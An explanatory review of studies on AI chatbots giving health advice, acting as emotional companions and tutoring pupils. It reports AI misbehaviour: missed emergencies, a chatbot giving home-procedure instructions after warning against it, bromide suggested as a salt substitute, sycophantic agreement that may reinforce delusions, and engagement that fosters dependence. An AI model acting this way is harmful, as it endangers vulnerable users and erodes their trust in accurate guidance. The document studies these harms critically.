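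False alarms were common too. When the message contained only symptoms and history, as a message from home usually would, the product told 95% of the patients who could safely have stayed at home that they should see a health professional. Its crisis banner for suicidal users appeared inconsistently. In one case, where the patient had a suicide method in mind, the banner appeared all 16 times when the message described only symptoms and never when it also included test results.

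OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company also said it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people had access. The researchers did make the chatbot choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and answer even if it would normally have asked a question. When a reviewer made a similar criticism, they replied that real patients' messages would be less complete than those in the study, so the chatbot was unlikely to perform better.

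A later experiment suggests that the test format matters a great deal. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the same 60 cases. On the asthma and ketoacidosis cases, the models' advice was not urgent enough 17% of the time in the original format. This rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, but was 21% when they sent the rewritten messages and asked for a single-letter answer.

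The free-text answers counted as failures typically advised the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a ketone test came back high. None told the patient to stay at home. Two of the tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also judged the free-text answers, and they classified this advice as "within 24–48 hours". A doctor who reviewed a sample of the answers doubted that the asthma patient with no test results needed an emergency department. So the 52% is not a general failure rate for health chatbots. The replication doesn't disprove the findings about ChatGPT Health either, because the researchers could not get access to the product, and they too sent a single message and never let the patient reply. Together, the two studies suggest that chatbots recognise unmistakable emergencies but are less reliable when the danger lies in how an illness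 is developing.

### Answers that are wrong, or wrong for this patient

Chatbots' error rate on general health questions depends heavily on what people ask. Researchers at Penn State found that chatbots answered everyday questions with nearly 76% accuracy. An audit in *BMJ Open* tested five chatbots in February 2025 on subjects chosen because they attract misinformation, such as cancer, vaccines and nutrition. HealthDay (2026) reported that two experts judged 49.6% of the answers problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

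An accurate answer can also harm the person who asked. Monica Agrawal and her team at Duke University studied 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots. As Spivey describes in *The hidden risks of asking AI for health advice*, patients often asked leading questions, such as what dose of a particular drug to take for a condition they had diagnosed themselves. The chatbot may give the correct dose for a condition the patient doesn't have. One user asked how to carry out a medical procedure at home. The chatbot warned that only a professional should do it, then gave step-by-step instructions.

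404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT* describes a 2025 case in which a 60-year-old man, worried about the effects of table salt (sodium chloride), asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he replaced salt with sodium bromide that he bought online. He then arrived at an emergency department with hallucinations, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had bromism, a form of poisoning that was common in the early 20th century, when doctors used bromide as a sedative. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, but not in food.

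The University of Washington doctors who published the case could not check what ChatGPT had told the man, according to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide without a specific health warning. This makes the man's account plausible, but he may have asked a different question or missed a warning.

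A single case can show that a type of harm is possible and how it might happen. The evidence that bromide made the man ill is strong, because bromide is a known poison with recognisable effects. The evidence that the chatbot led him to take it is weaker, since it rests on his own account. The case can't show how often such things happen, or whether he would have found the same idea through a search engine. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson cited the company's terms, under which its services are not for diagnosing or treating any condition. OpenAI said much the same about ChatGPT Health when it launched the product five months later.

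### Believing wrong answers and ignoring right ones

A wrong answer does less damage if the patient doubts it. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether lay readers doubt inaccurate AI answers. They took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors reply, and had GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT, answer them too. Four doctors rated the AI answers for accuracy, and the researchers sorted the answers into high- and low-accuracy groups.

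In the first of three experiments, each with about 100 people, readers guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance. In the second, 96 people imagined themselves as the patient and rated answers without knowing the source.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
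| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Like User A in the invented example earlier, readers were nearly as willing to follow the poor AI answers as the good ones, and the differences in that row are too small to be statistically reliable. In the third experiment, telling readers that a doctor had written the answers made them trust the accurate AI answers more, but not the inaccurate ones.

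The paper's title overstates its evidence. An answer could count as low accuracy if three of the four doctors marked it "maybe" and none marked it wrong. Those doctors knew that an AI had written the answers, and in a follow-up test, doctors who knew this gave AI answers lower marks. The real doctors' replies, which readers found harder to understand, were quick forum posts, sometimes full of typing errors. The experiment is still good evidence that lay readers can't easily spot a weak medical answer when it is clearly written.

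A chatbot's stated confidence is little help in judging whether its advice is right. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the models reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including all 23 cases in which they underrated an emergency.

People also disregard good advice, as participants in the Oxford study sometimes did when they ignored the chatbot's correct diagnosis. Shekar and colleagues' readers judged one finished answer, whereas the Oxford participants had to draw a conclusion from a whole conversation, so the two findings need not conflict.

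Even a single reply can be hard to act on. In May 2026 Hua and colleagues told ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The reply advised sitting down and sipping water, then gave a long list of symptoms that would justify calling an ambulance, a list of common causes, and finally several questions. Each part was reasonable, but the questions mattered most, and a dizzy person might never reach them. The conditional advice that Fraile Navarro and colleagues describe has a similar weakness. "Go to hospital if your ketones are high" is sound only if the patient can test for ketones and does so.

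### Why ECRI ranked chatbots first

In January 2026 ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its annual list of health technology hazards, above a lack of preparation for system outages and missed recalls of diabetes equipment. ECRI cited chatbots' rapid adoption, the lack of regulatory oversight and growing evidence of unsafe advice, according to RISE's *AI chatbot misuse tops annual list of health technology hazards*. Chatbots had suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts. In one test, a chatbot approved placing a piece of medical equipment where it would have put the patient at risk of burns, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard*.

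The ranking reflects ECRI's judgement about which hazards most need attention, and does not mean that chatbots injure more patients than anything else on the list. ECRI draws on incident investigations, databases of reported problems and its own tests. The hazard covers misuse by doctors and hospital staff as well as patients asking about symptoms. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI deliberately tested only general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and left out health products such as ChatGPT Health.

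### Compared with what?

For most patients at home, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a search engine, a relative or waiting. The Oxford study is the best comparison with search. People who used search did slightly better, although most people in both groups failed to identify the condition. A repeat of the study might produce different results because newer chatbots ask more questions. Google also now shows AI-written summaries with its search results, so a control group that searched the web would be using a language model too.

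A 2015 review of 23 online symptom checkers, which Breda and colleagues cite, found that they put the correct diagnosis first in only 34% of evaluations. The Google chatbot's results look far better, but they count the correct diagnosis if it appears anywhere among five, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

None of these studies compared a chatbot with no advice at all. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that chatbots' advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a second cousin's. His opinion is informed, but it is easiest to accept where a mistake would do little harm. For someone whose asthma is getting worse, a reassuring answer could be more dangerous than none, because worry might have sent them to hospital. Adam Rodman, who studies AI at Harvard Medical School, discourages people from using chatbots to judge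 emergencies. He recommends using them just before or after an appointment, to prepare questions or to understand what the doctor said.

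## What happens when a chatbot serves as therapist or confidant?

Emotional support is harder to judge than medical advice because there is often no correct answer to compare a reply with. Researchers instead measure how people feel before and after weeks of use. Their trials have found mostly modest, short-term benefits and some early signs of emotional dependence.

### The Therabot trial

The best evidence of benefit comes from a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that a laboratory at Dartmouth in the United States has been developing since 2019 with advice from psychologists and psychiatrists. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned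 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users to chat every day for four weeks, and they could continue without prompts for another four.

*First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (Dartmouth, 2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users of the chatbot Therabot who had depression and 31% among those with anxiety. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% among users at risk of an eating disorder. These figures compare users with their own starting point, and people who join a trial when they feel bad tend to improve anyway. Over eight weeks, users with depression improved by about 8 points on a 27-point questionnaire, while people with depression on the waiting list improved by about 4. So roughly half of the improvement would probably have happened without Therabot, though the other half is still a large effect for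 an app.

A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, because the people on it know they are getting no treatment. The researchers described Therabot's results as comparable to those of outpatient therapy, but they were comparing its users with patients in other studies.

Staff also monitored the conversations. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something Therabot had said, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders*. That is about one contact for every four users, so the trial tested a chatbot supervised by clinicians. Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist and the study's first author, said that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health.

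Participants rated their "therapeutic alliance" with Therabot, meaning trust and a sense of working together, about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist. They spent an average of six hours with it and often started conversations themselves, sometimes in the middle of the night. Nicholas Jacobson, who runs the laboratory, had not expected people to "almost treat the software like a friend". A strong alliance tends to go with better results in therapy, but the same bond with an AI companion might be the beginning of dependence.

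### Comparisons with group therapy, ChatGPT and small talk

Other trials have used a more demanding comparison than a waiting list. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to 12 weeks of a therapy chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. On a 21-point anxiety scale, Kai's users finished 2.17 points lower than the group therapy participants and 2.15 points lower than the students on the waiting list. Group therapy therefore had no measurable effect on anxiety in this trial, so the result doesn't show that Kai is better than human therapy that works. On depression, Kai did better than the waiting list but not better than group therapy, and it had no effect on post-traumatic stress.

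Kai also had human support. Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* describes a team, on call at all hours, that the software alerts when a user seems to be at risk. The university ran the study with Kai's maker. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reports that about 35% of each group had dropped out by the three-month follow-up.

Most people who confide in a chatbot use a general-purpose one with no such team. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, gave 147 adults a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or nothing for three weeks. Compared with the group that got nothing, both chatbot groups improved on one depression questionnaire by a little under half a standard deviation, usually considered a small to medium effect. The two chatbots did equally well, but neither produced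 a clear benefit on a second depression questionnaire, or on anxiety or wellbeing. With about 50 people per group, the trial could easily have missed a real difference between the chatbots, so it doesn't establish that ChatGPT is as good as a purpose-built product.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether a chatbot's advice does more good than pleasant conversation. In the study, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with their health, career or relationships, or about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, wellbeing was no better among those who had discussed a problem than among those who had discussed hobbies. Yet 76% of the first group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and more than 60% said they had even when the advice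 was about something consequential. These figures probably overstate how many people acted on the advice, since 60% of the hobby group also said they had followed advice. The researchers judged only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages potentially harmful, and a filter blocked those before participants saw them.

Longer studies are less encouraging. In *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, Yesil (2026) reports that giving new and expectant mothers a generative chatbot did not reduce their anxiety or depression over a year. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a review of 18 trials with 3,477 participants, in which chatbots slightly reduced depression and anxiety, but the effects had disappeared by the three-month follow-up. In *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, Yesil (2026) reports that a more recent review found generative AI modestly reduced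 symptoms of depression, but that the trials were too weak to show that the technology itself was responsible.

### Does heavy use make people lonelier?

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose. Participants assigned personal topics might, for example, ask ChatGPT to help them reflect on what they were most grateful for.

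The assigned conditions made very little difference. After adjustment for time spent chatting, people who used a voice ended the month 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who typed, on a scale from 1 to 4, and about 0.1 points less emotionally dependent, on a scale from 1 to 5. Being assigned personal topics made people very slightly lonelier than choosing topics freely, but also slightly less dependent. Even these small effects are uncertain, because people talked for longer than they typed, so adjusting for time removes part of the effect of voice.

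Participants chose how long to chat beyond the required minimum, and their daily averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes. In the finding that attracted the most attention, those who chatted longer finished the month lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. Because the researchers did not assign chat time, this correlation does not show that longer chats caused the changes. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more.

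Loneliness fell slightly across the whole group, and so did time spent with other people. The study had no group without a chatbot, so either change could have come from something else, such as the holidays.

### Chatbots that try to be friends

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and confided in the user. They did this with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to strengthen or weaken a trait.

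In the main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later. The table compares the friendlier versions with the colder ones in the main trial.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session (0–100) | +11 |
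| How engaging, twentieth session (0–100) | +4 |
| Feeling understood (0–100) | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Reliance, such as acting on its advice (0–100) | +2.7 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04, not significant |

The friendly versions lost much of their appeal within a month, but people became more attached to them without becoming healthier. Kirk and colleagues call this a gap between "liking" and "wanting", a pattern also seen in addiction. In the main trial, 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. The researchers estimate that the friendly versions caused one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also personal. These cases are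 patterns in ordinary adults' questionnaire answers, not diagnosed disorders.

The moderately friendly versions produced the most attachment, while the friendliest put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from neutral to the level of friendliness that had the greatest effect. Talking about personal matters increased reliance by 8.6 points, about three times as much as a friendly manner did. Letting the chatbot remember earlier conversations had almost no effect on attachment, which counts against the idea that memory makes people attached to a companion.

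People who discussed personal matters ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. A comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that talking about politics helped a little and talking about personal problems made no difference. That comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two trials.

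### How many people are affected?

The survey at the start of the main trial also appears in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A third of the 2,028 participants had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

AISI also studied how users reacted when the companion service character.ai stopped working one day in June. Posts in its Reddit forum rose to more than 30 times the usual number. Many users described anxiety, restlessness or trouble sleeping, and some called it withdrawal. The posts are good evidence that some users depend on the product, but they can't show how many, because any popular service gets complaints when it fails and the people who post are probably the most attached.

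OpenAI can search real conversations for signs of distress. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show such signs in a given week. The last column applies the percentages to 800 million users, the estimate that Luettgau and colleagues cite for that period.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
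| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each sign, had outside clinicians review them and looked for matching conversations. It warns that the estimates may change a lot as its methods improve, because rare events are hard to count. Suppose 1,500 people in a million are suicidal, and a system detects 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It will flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so counting everyone it flags would overstate the true number by more than 50%. OpenAI published no error rates with its estimates. The system also misses anyone who hides their distress.

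The estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused any of this distress, since people may turn to it because they are already in crisis. The 0.15% for attachment also doesn't contradict the 23% in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, because OpenAI was looking for people whose attachment seemed to come at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. That is much closer to emotional dependence than a rise in a questionnaire score is. OpenAI does not appear to have updated the estimates since, although it released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

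### How reassurance can keep anxiety going

Suppose a man is afraid that a mole on his arm is cancer, although his doctor has told him it isn't. He describes it to a chatbot, which says it sounds harmless, and he feels better. He learns that asking brings relief, so he asks again when the doubt returns. Because he always asks, he never discovers that the fear would have faded without an answer, and he gets no practice at living with a small uncertainty. Therapists who treat obsessive-compulsive disorder or health anxiety know this cycle well, and part of the treatment is learning not to ask. A wife or a friend will eventually get tired of the question, but a chatbot will keep answering it.

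The trial by Kirk and colleagues found direct evidence for the relief. People's mood was slightly better after talking to the friendlier versions than to the colder ones, though this benefit shrank over the month. Evidence for the rest of the cycle comes from what therapists know about reassurance from people, and none of the trials above set out to test it with chatbots.

Chatbots can work differently. When a user says they feel nervous and overwhelmed, Therabot might suggest that they step back and ask why they feel that way. Anxiety fell among Therabot's users.

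### How agreement can strengthen a delusion

A delusion can begin as a suspicion that the person only half believes. If they mention it to a chatbot and the chatbot agrees, they may take this as a second opinion. They then write with more conviction. Because the model works from the whole conversation, its later replies build on the earlier agreement. The person may also stop raising the idea with friends who would challenge it.

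Empty agreement from a chatbot can make someone too confident in a suspicion. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that the neighbours are spying on them, and assumes that a chatbot is four times as likely to agree if the suspicion is true as if it is false. On that assumption, one agreement should raise their belief to 31%, a second to 64% and a third to 88%. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its agreement is not evidence, and their belief should stay at 10%. Real delusions are less orderly, and people who have them often ignore evidence altogether.

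Experiments support the early steps. Models tend to agree with users, and in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, affirmation made people more certain that they were right in a quarrel. But the participants were not psychotic, and a quarrel is very different from a delusion. Only case reports support the step from agreement to psychosis, and in those the illness may have come first. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots. The review concluded that it was still unclear how often sycophancy occurs or how much it affects users.

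Developers can train a chatbot not to agree with a user's delusions. In an example that OpenAI published, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The chatbot replies that no aircraft can do this, acknowledges the user's fear and suggests talking to a professional, a friend or a doctor.

### How comfort can delay human help

The same reply ends by inviting the user to keep talking to the chatbot. The invitation is kind, and it may also help explain why people put off getting other help. Distress often leads people to finally call a doctor or tell a parent. If talking to a chatbot eases some of that distress, they can put off the call until the next day, when the chatbot will be available again. Each delay may be reasonable, but nobody who could act learns that anything is wrong.

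Some evidence supports several of these steps. The trial by Kirk and colleagues found both the short-term lift in mood and a greater wish for AI companionship later. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which uses data from the trial by Fang and colleagues among others, reports that such support shifts people's preferences even when they did not choose it. The evidence that chatbots displace contact with other people is only correlational. Fang and colleagues found a link between heavy use and less socialising, and *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower wellbeing through reduced contact with people. None of these trials measured whether chatbot use delayed anyone from seeing a doctor.

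Evidence for that final step comes from individual cases, some of which have led to lawsuits. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT before her death but did not tell her parents, her best friend or her therapist. Nobody can know whether she would have told one of them without the chatbot, since many people hide such thoughts from everyone.

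### When there is no therapist to replace

Many users have no therapist for a chatbot to replace. Jacobson says the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider, and almost 75% of Therabot's users were receiving no other treatment. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that even in rich countries only 23% of people with depression get minimally adequate treatment, and that waits average more than three months. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions in which people often said they had turned to AI when their existing support felt insufficient.

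This argument is strong for people with mild or moderate symptoms, because the trials suggest that a chatbot is likely to help them a little for a few weeks and unlikely to do much harm. It is weaker for people who are suicidal or losing touch with reality. They have the most to lose from a delay, and the trials provide the least evidence about how they would fare with an unsupervised chatbot. Therabot and Kai both had staff who could step in, and Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone already in psychiatric treatment.

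A chatbot can also displace people who are not therapists, such as a flatmate whom a lonely student could talk to during a three-month wait for therapy. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one study in which an AI companion eased loneliness about as well as a conversation with a human stranger. In another, texting daily with a randomly assigned fellow participant reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

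## Do pupils learn less when a chatbot teaches them?

When pupils can use a chatbot for homework, only a test without it shows what they can do alone. *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) describes a Brown University course that had banned AI, where students averaged 96% on a take-home midterm. The professor then moved the final exam to a supervised room, and the average fell to 49%. The final may have been harder, and many students dropped the course to avoid it, so the gap doesn't measure how much learning was lost. Measuring that takes an experiment in which some pupils practise with a chatbot, others practise without one, and all then sit the same exam unaided.

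### The Turkish experiment

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers ran four 90-minute maths sessions with nearly a thousand pupils at a large secondary school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each session a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised on set problems, and they then sat an exam without notes or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

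The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three groups, which differed only in how pupils practised. One group had textbooks and notes. Another could also use GPT Base, a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 with brief instructions to help with the problem. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with much longer instructions to give hints, ask to see the pupil's work and never reveal the full solution. These instructions also included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers.

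The table uses scores from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The score for each of the two chatbot groups is the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect.

| Score out of 100 | Textbook and notes | Plain chatbot | Guarded tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised a practice score of 28.4 by 13.7 marks (48%), and the guarded tutor raised it by 36.1 marks (127%). In the exam, which pupils took without help, those who had used the plain chatbot scored 5.4 marks (17%) lower than the textbook group. Those who had used the guarded tutor did not score measurably differently from the textbook group.

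Pupils who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, though they had. Those who had used the guarded tutor thought they had done significantly better, but they hadn't. A school that relied on its pupils' opinions would have misjudged both products.

The harm may have come from the chatbot teaching pupils wrong methods, or from pupils copying its answers without learning anything. When the researchers sent GPT Base the pupils' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. But its reasoning errors on a practice problem lowered pupils' scores on that problem without clearly affecting their scores on the matching exam problem, as one would expect if they had never absorbed the method. Pupils also seemed to copy simple arithmetic slips, which they could have caught, as readily as faulty reasoning. Bastani and colleagues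 conclude that pupils used the chatbot as a "crutch".

The evidence for copying is good but indirect. GPT Tutor both had the correct solutions and withheld them from pupils, so the experiment can't show whether having the solutions or withholding them protected pupils. Practice marks also counted towards grades, which gave pupils a reason to copy, though ordinary homework often counts towards grades too.

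The exam came straight after the practice, so nobody knows how long the difference lasted. Dolan (2026) also points out in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that the study covered one subject in one school when chatbots were still a novelty. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the team had tested a single tool with "fairly simple prompt engineering".

### Two trials that found gains

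Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, tested a chatbot on 194 physics undergraduates at Harvard. Over two consecutive weeks, each student learned one topic from the chatbot and another in class, and half started with the chatbot. The class was a demanding comparison because experienced instructors had students work through problems together and gave them feedback, which usually teaches more than a lecture. The published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), reports that students learned more from the chatbot, and in less time.

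No tutor checked the chatbot's messages as students worked, but the researchers had prepared it carefully. According to the American broadcaster KQED, it used the same activities as the class and the feedback notes Gregory Kestin had planned to use there. The researchers instructed it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. Kestin told KQED that he did not mean AI should replace professors. His students were unusually able, and two lessons are too few to show whether they would have kept working this way all term.

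*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools that already used Eedi's maths website. Of these pupils, 91 received a hint written in advance when they got a question wrong. The other 74 entered a written chat instead, and the website chose at random each time whether a human tutor would write the messages or LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, would draft them. A qualified teacher, one of 17 in the trial, read each draft and could change or replace it before the pupil saw it.

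| Result after a wrong answer | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question right on second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Misconception resolved | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row matters most because pupils answered that question without help. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 ahead. The comparison with written hints is much more certain. But pupils could reach the next topic soon after the chat, so this doesn't measure what they remembered months later.

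The tutors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's drafts unchanged. They stepped in most often because the model kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. Only five factual errors were reported in 3,617 drafts, but the check seems to have covered only the drafts that tutors changed, so it would have missed any error that a tutor approved. Google and Eedi, which ran the trial, both had an interest in a good result.

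These pupils had less opportunity to copy than those in Turkey, because they had to attempt a question before the chat opened and the model had instructions not to reveal the answer. The two trials therefore don't contradict the Turkish result, since neither gave students a plain chatbot to use without restrictions.

### What the research as a whole supports

The fullest survey of this research is the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University. By the end of June 2026 the hub had collected 1,686 papers, of which 52 met the review's standard for strong evidence of cause and effect. Of the 868 papers in the latest round, 201 were randomised trials or similar comparisons, but only 32 of those met the standard. A language model did much of the initial screening, so the review may have missed some good studies.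 The Harvard trial is not among the 52.

Walker and colleagues find in their review that AI seems better for learning when students use it to explain material or guide their practice than when it produces the work for them, though neither use helps consistently. Schwartz (2026) notes in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, an Education Week report on the review, that almost all the promising uses came with caveats.

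Deming, an economist at Harvard, is more hopeful. He read 75 studies and counted 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. A year earlier, with far fewer studies available, he had been a pessimist. To check whether researchers were hiding bad results, he looked at 14 studies whose plans were public in advance. Nine were positive, almost the same proportion as in the full set. But his count gives a one-hour session with 20 students the same weight as a year with thousands, and it can't show what happens to pupils who use a chatbot in the ways the trials prevented. Deming thinks that letting AI do the thinking is bad for learning, and that uncontrolled use in most classrooms is the worst way to use it.

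How students use chatbots when left alone therefore matters a great deal. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of science and technology students in which 54% said they used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% said they used it as a shortcut to answers. The true share who use it as a shortcut may be higher, because students were describing their own behaviour.

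The evidence is less clear on whether a tutor should hold back the answer. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in which 199 American college students learned more when a chatbot gave the answer with an explanation at once than when it began with encouragement and hints. The students had joined through a research website and had no homework grade to gain by copying, which may be why the answers did them no harm. In another trial, with 122 secondary pupils in Belgium and Spain, step-by-step reasoning helped more than a bare solution. A worked answer can teach a pupil who reads it, but many pupils in Turkey apparently didn't read theirs. Several companies now sell study modes that try to prevent this by asking questions first.

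### Tests days or weeks later

Only a few good studies tested students again after a delay. The table lists four for which the length of the delay is known, using summaries by Walker and colleagues.

| Learners | Used AI for | Delay | Result compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 American high school pupils | Studying neuroscience | 3–7 days | Better |
| 211 American undergraduates | Studying a topic and writing an essay | 1 week | Better |
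| 22 university programmers | Coding | About 1 week | No gain |
| 85 Brazilian undergraduates | Preparing a presentation | 45 days | Worse |

The second row comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). Students studied an unfamiliar subject and wrote an essay in a supervised room, with or without AI. Those with AI scored higher on a test taken without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had let it write for them. The researchers assigned access to AI at random but not the way students used it, so the students who let it write for them may have been less interested from the start.

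In the Brazilian study, students who used ChatGPT spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 hours for the others, and then did worse on a surprise test. They may have learned as much per hour but studied for less time. If so, the result is just as bad for a teacher, but pupils could remedy it by spending the time they save on more practice.

Large trials with younger pupils have found small effects or none. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) added an AI tutor to a maths practice website for more than 6,000 American pupils aged about 11 to 14. The tutor made pupils more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake, but it slowed them down, and they completed fewer questions. On a delayed test they did no better overall than pupils who had used the website without AI. The only sign that pupils learned more came from those who had to get three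 answers right in a row before moving on, and their gain was marginal and limited mainly to one exercise they had practised.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. In daily sessions for pupils who were behind in maths, some were assigned to use Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. They gained 1.3 national percentile places per term, about what Khan Academy's exercises achieve without AI. Khanmigo won't give answers, so pupils have to talk to it to get help. Nearly all of them tried it at least once, but the typical pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Many messages were just an answer or a click on a suggested question. Philip Oreopoulos told the education news site Chalkbeat that Khanmigo was ready for a keen, engaged student, but that most students were not using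 it that way.

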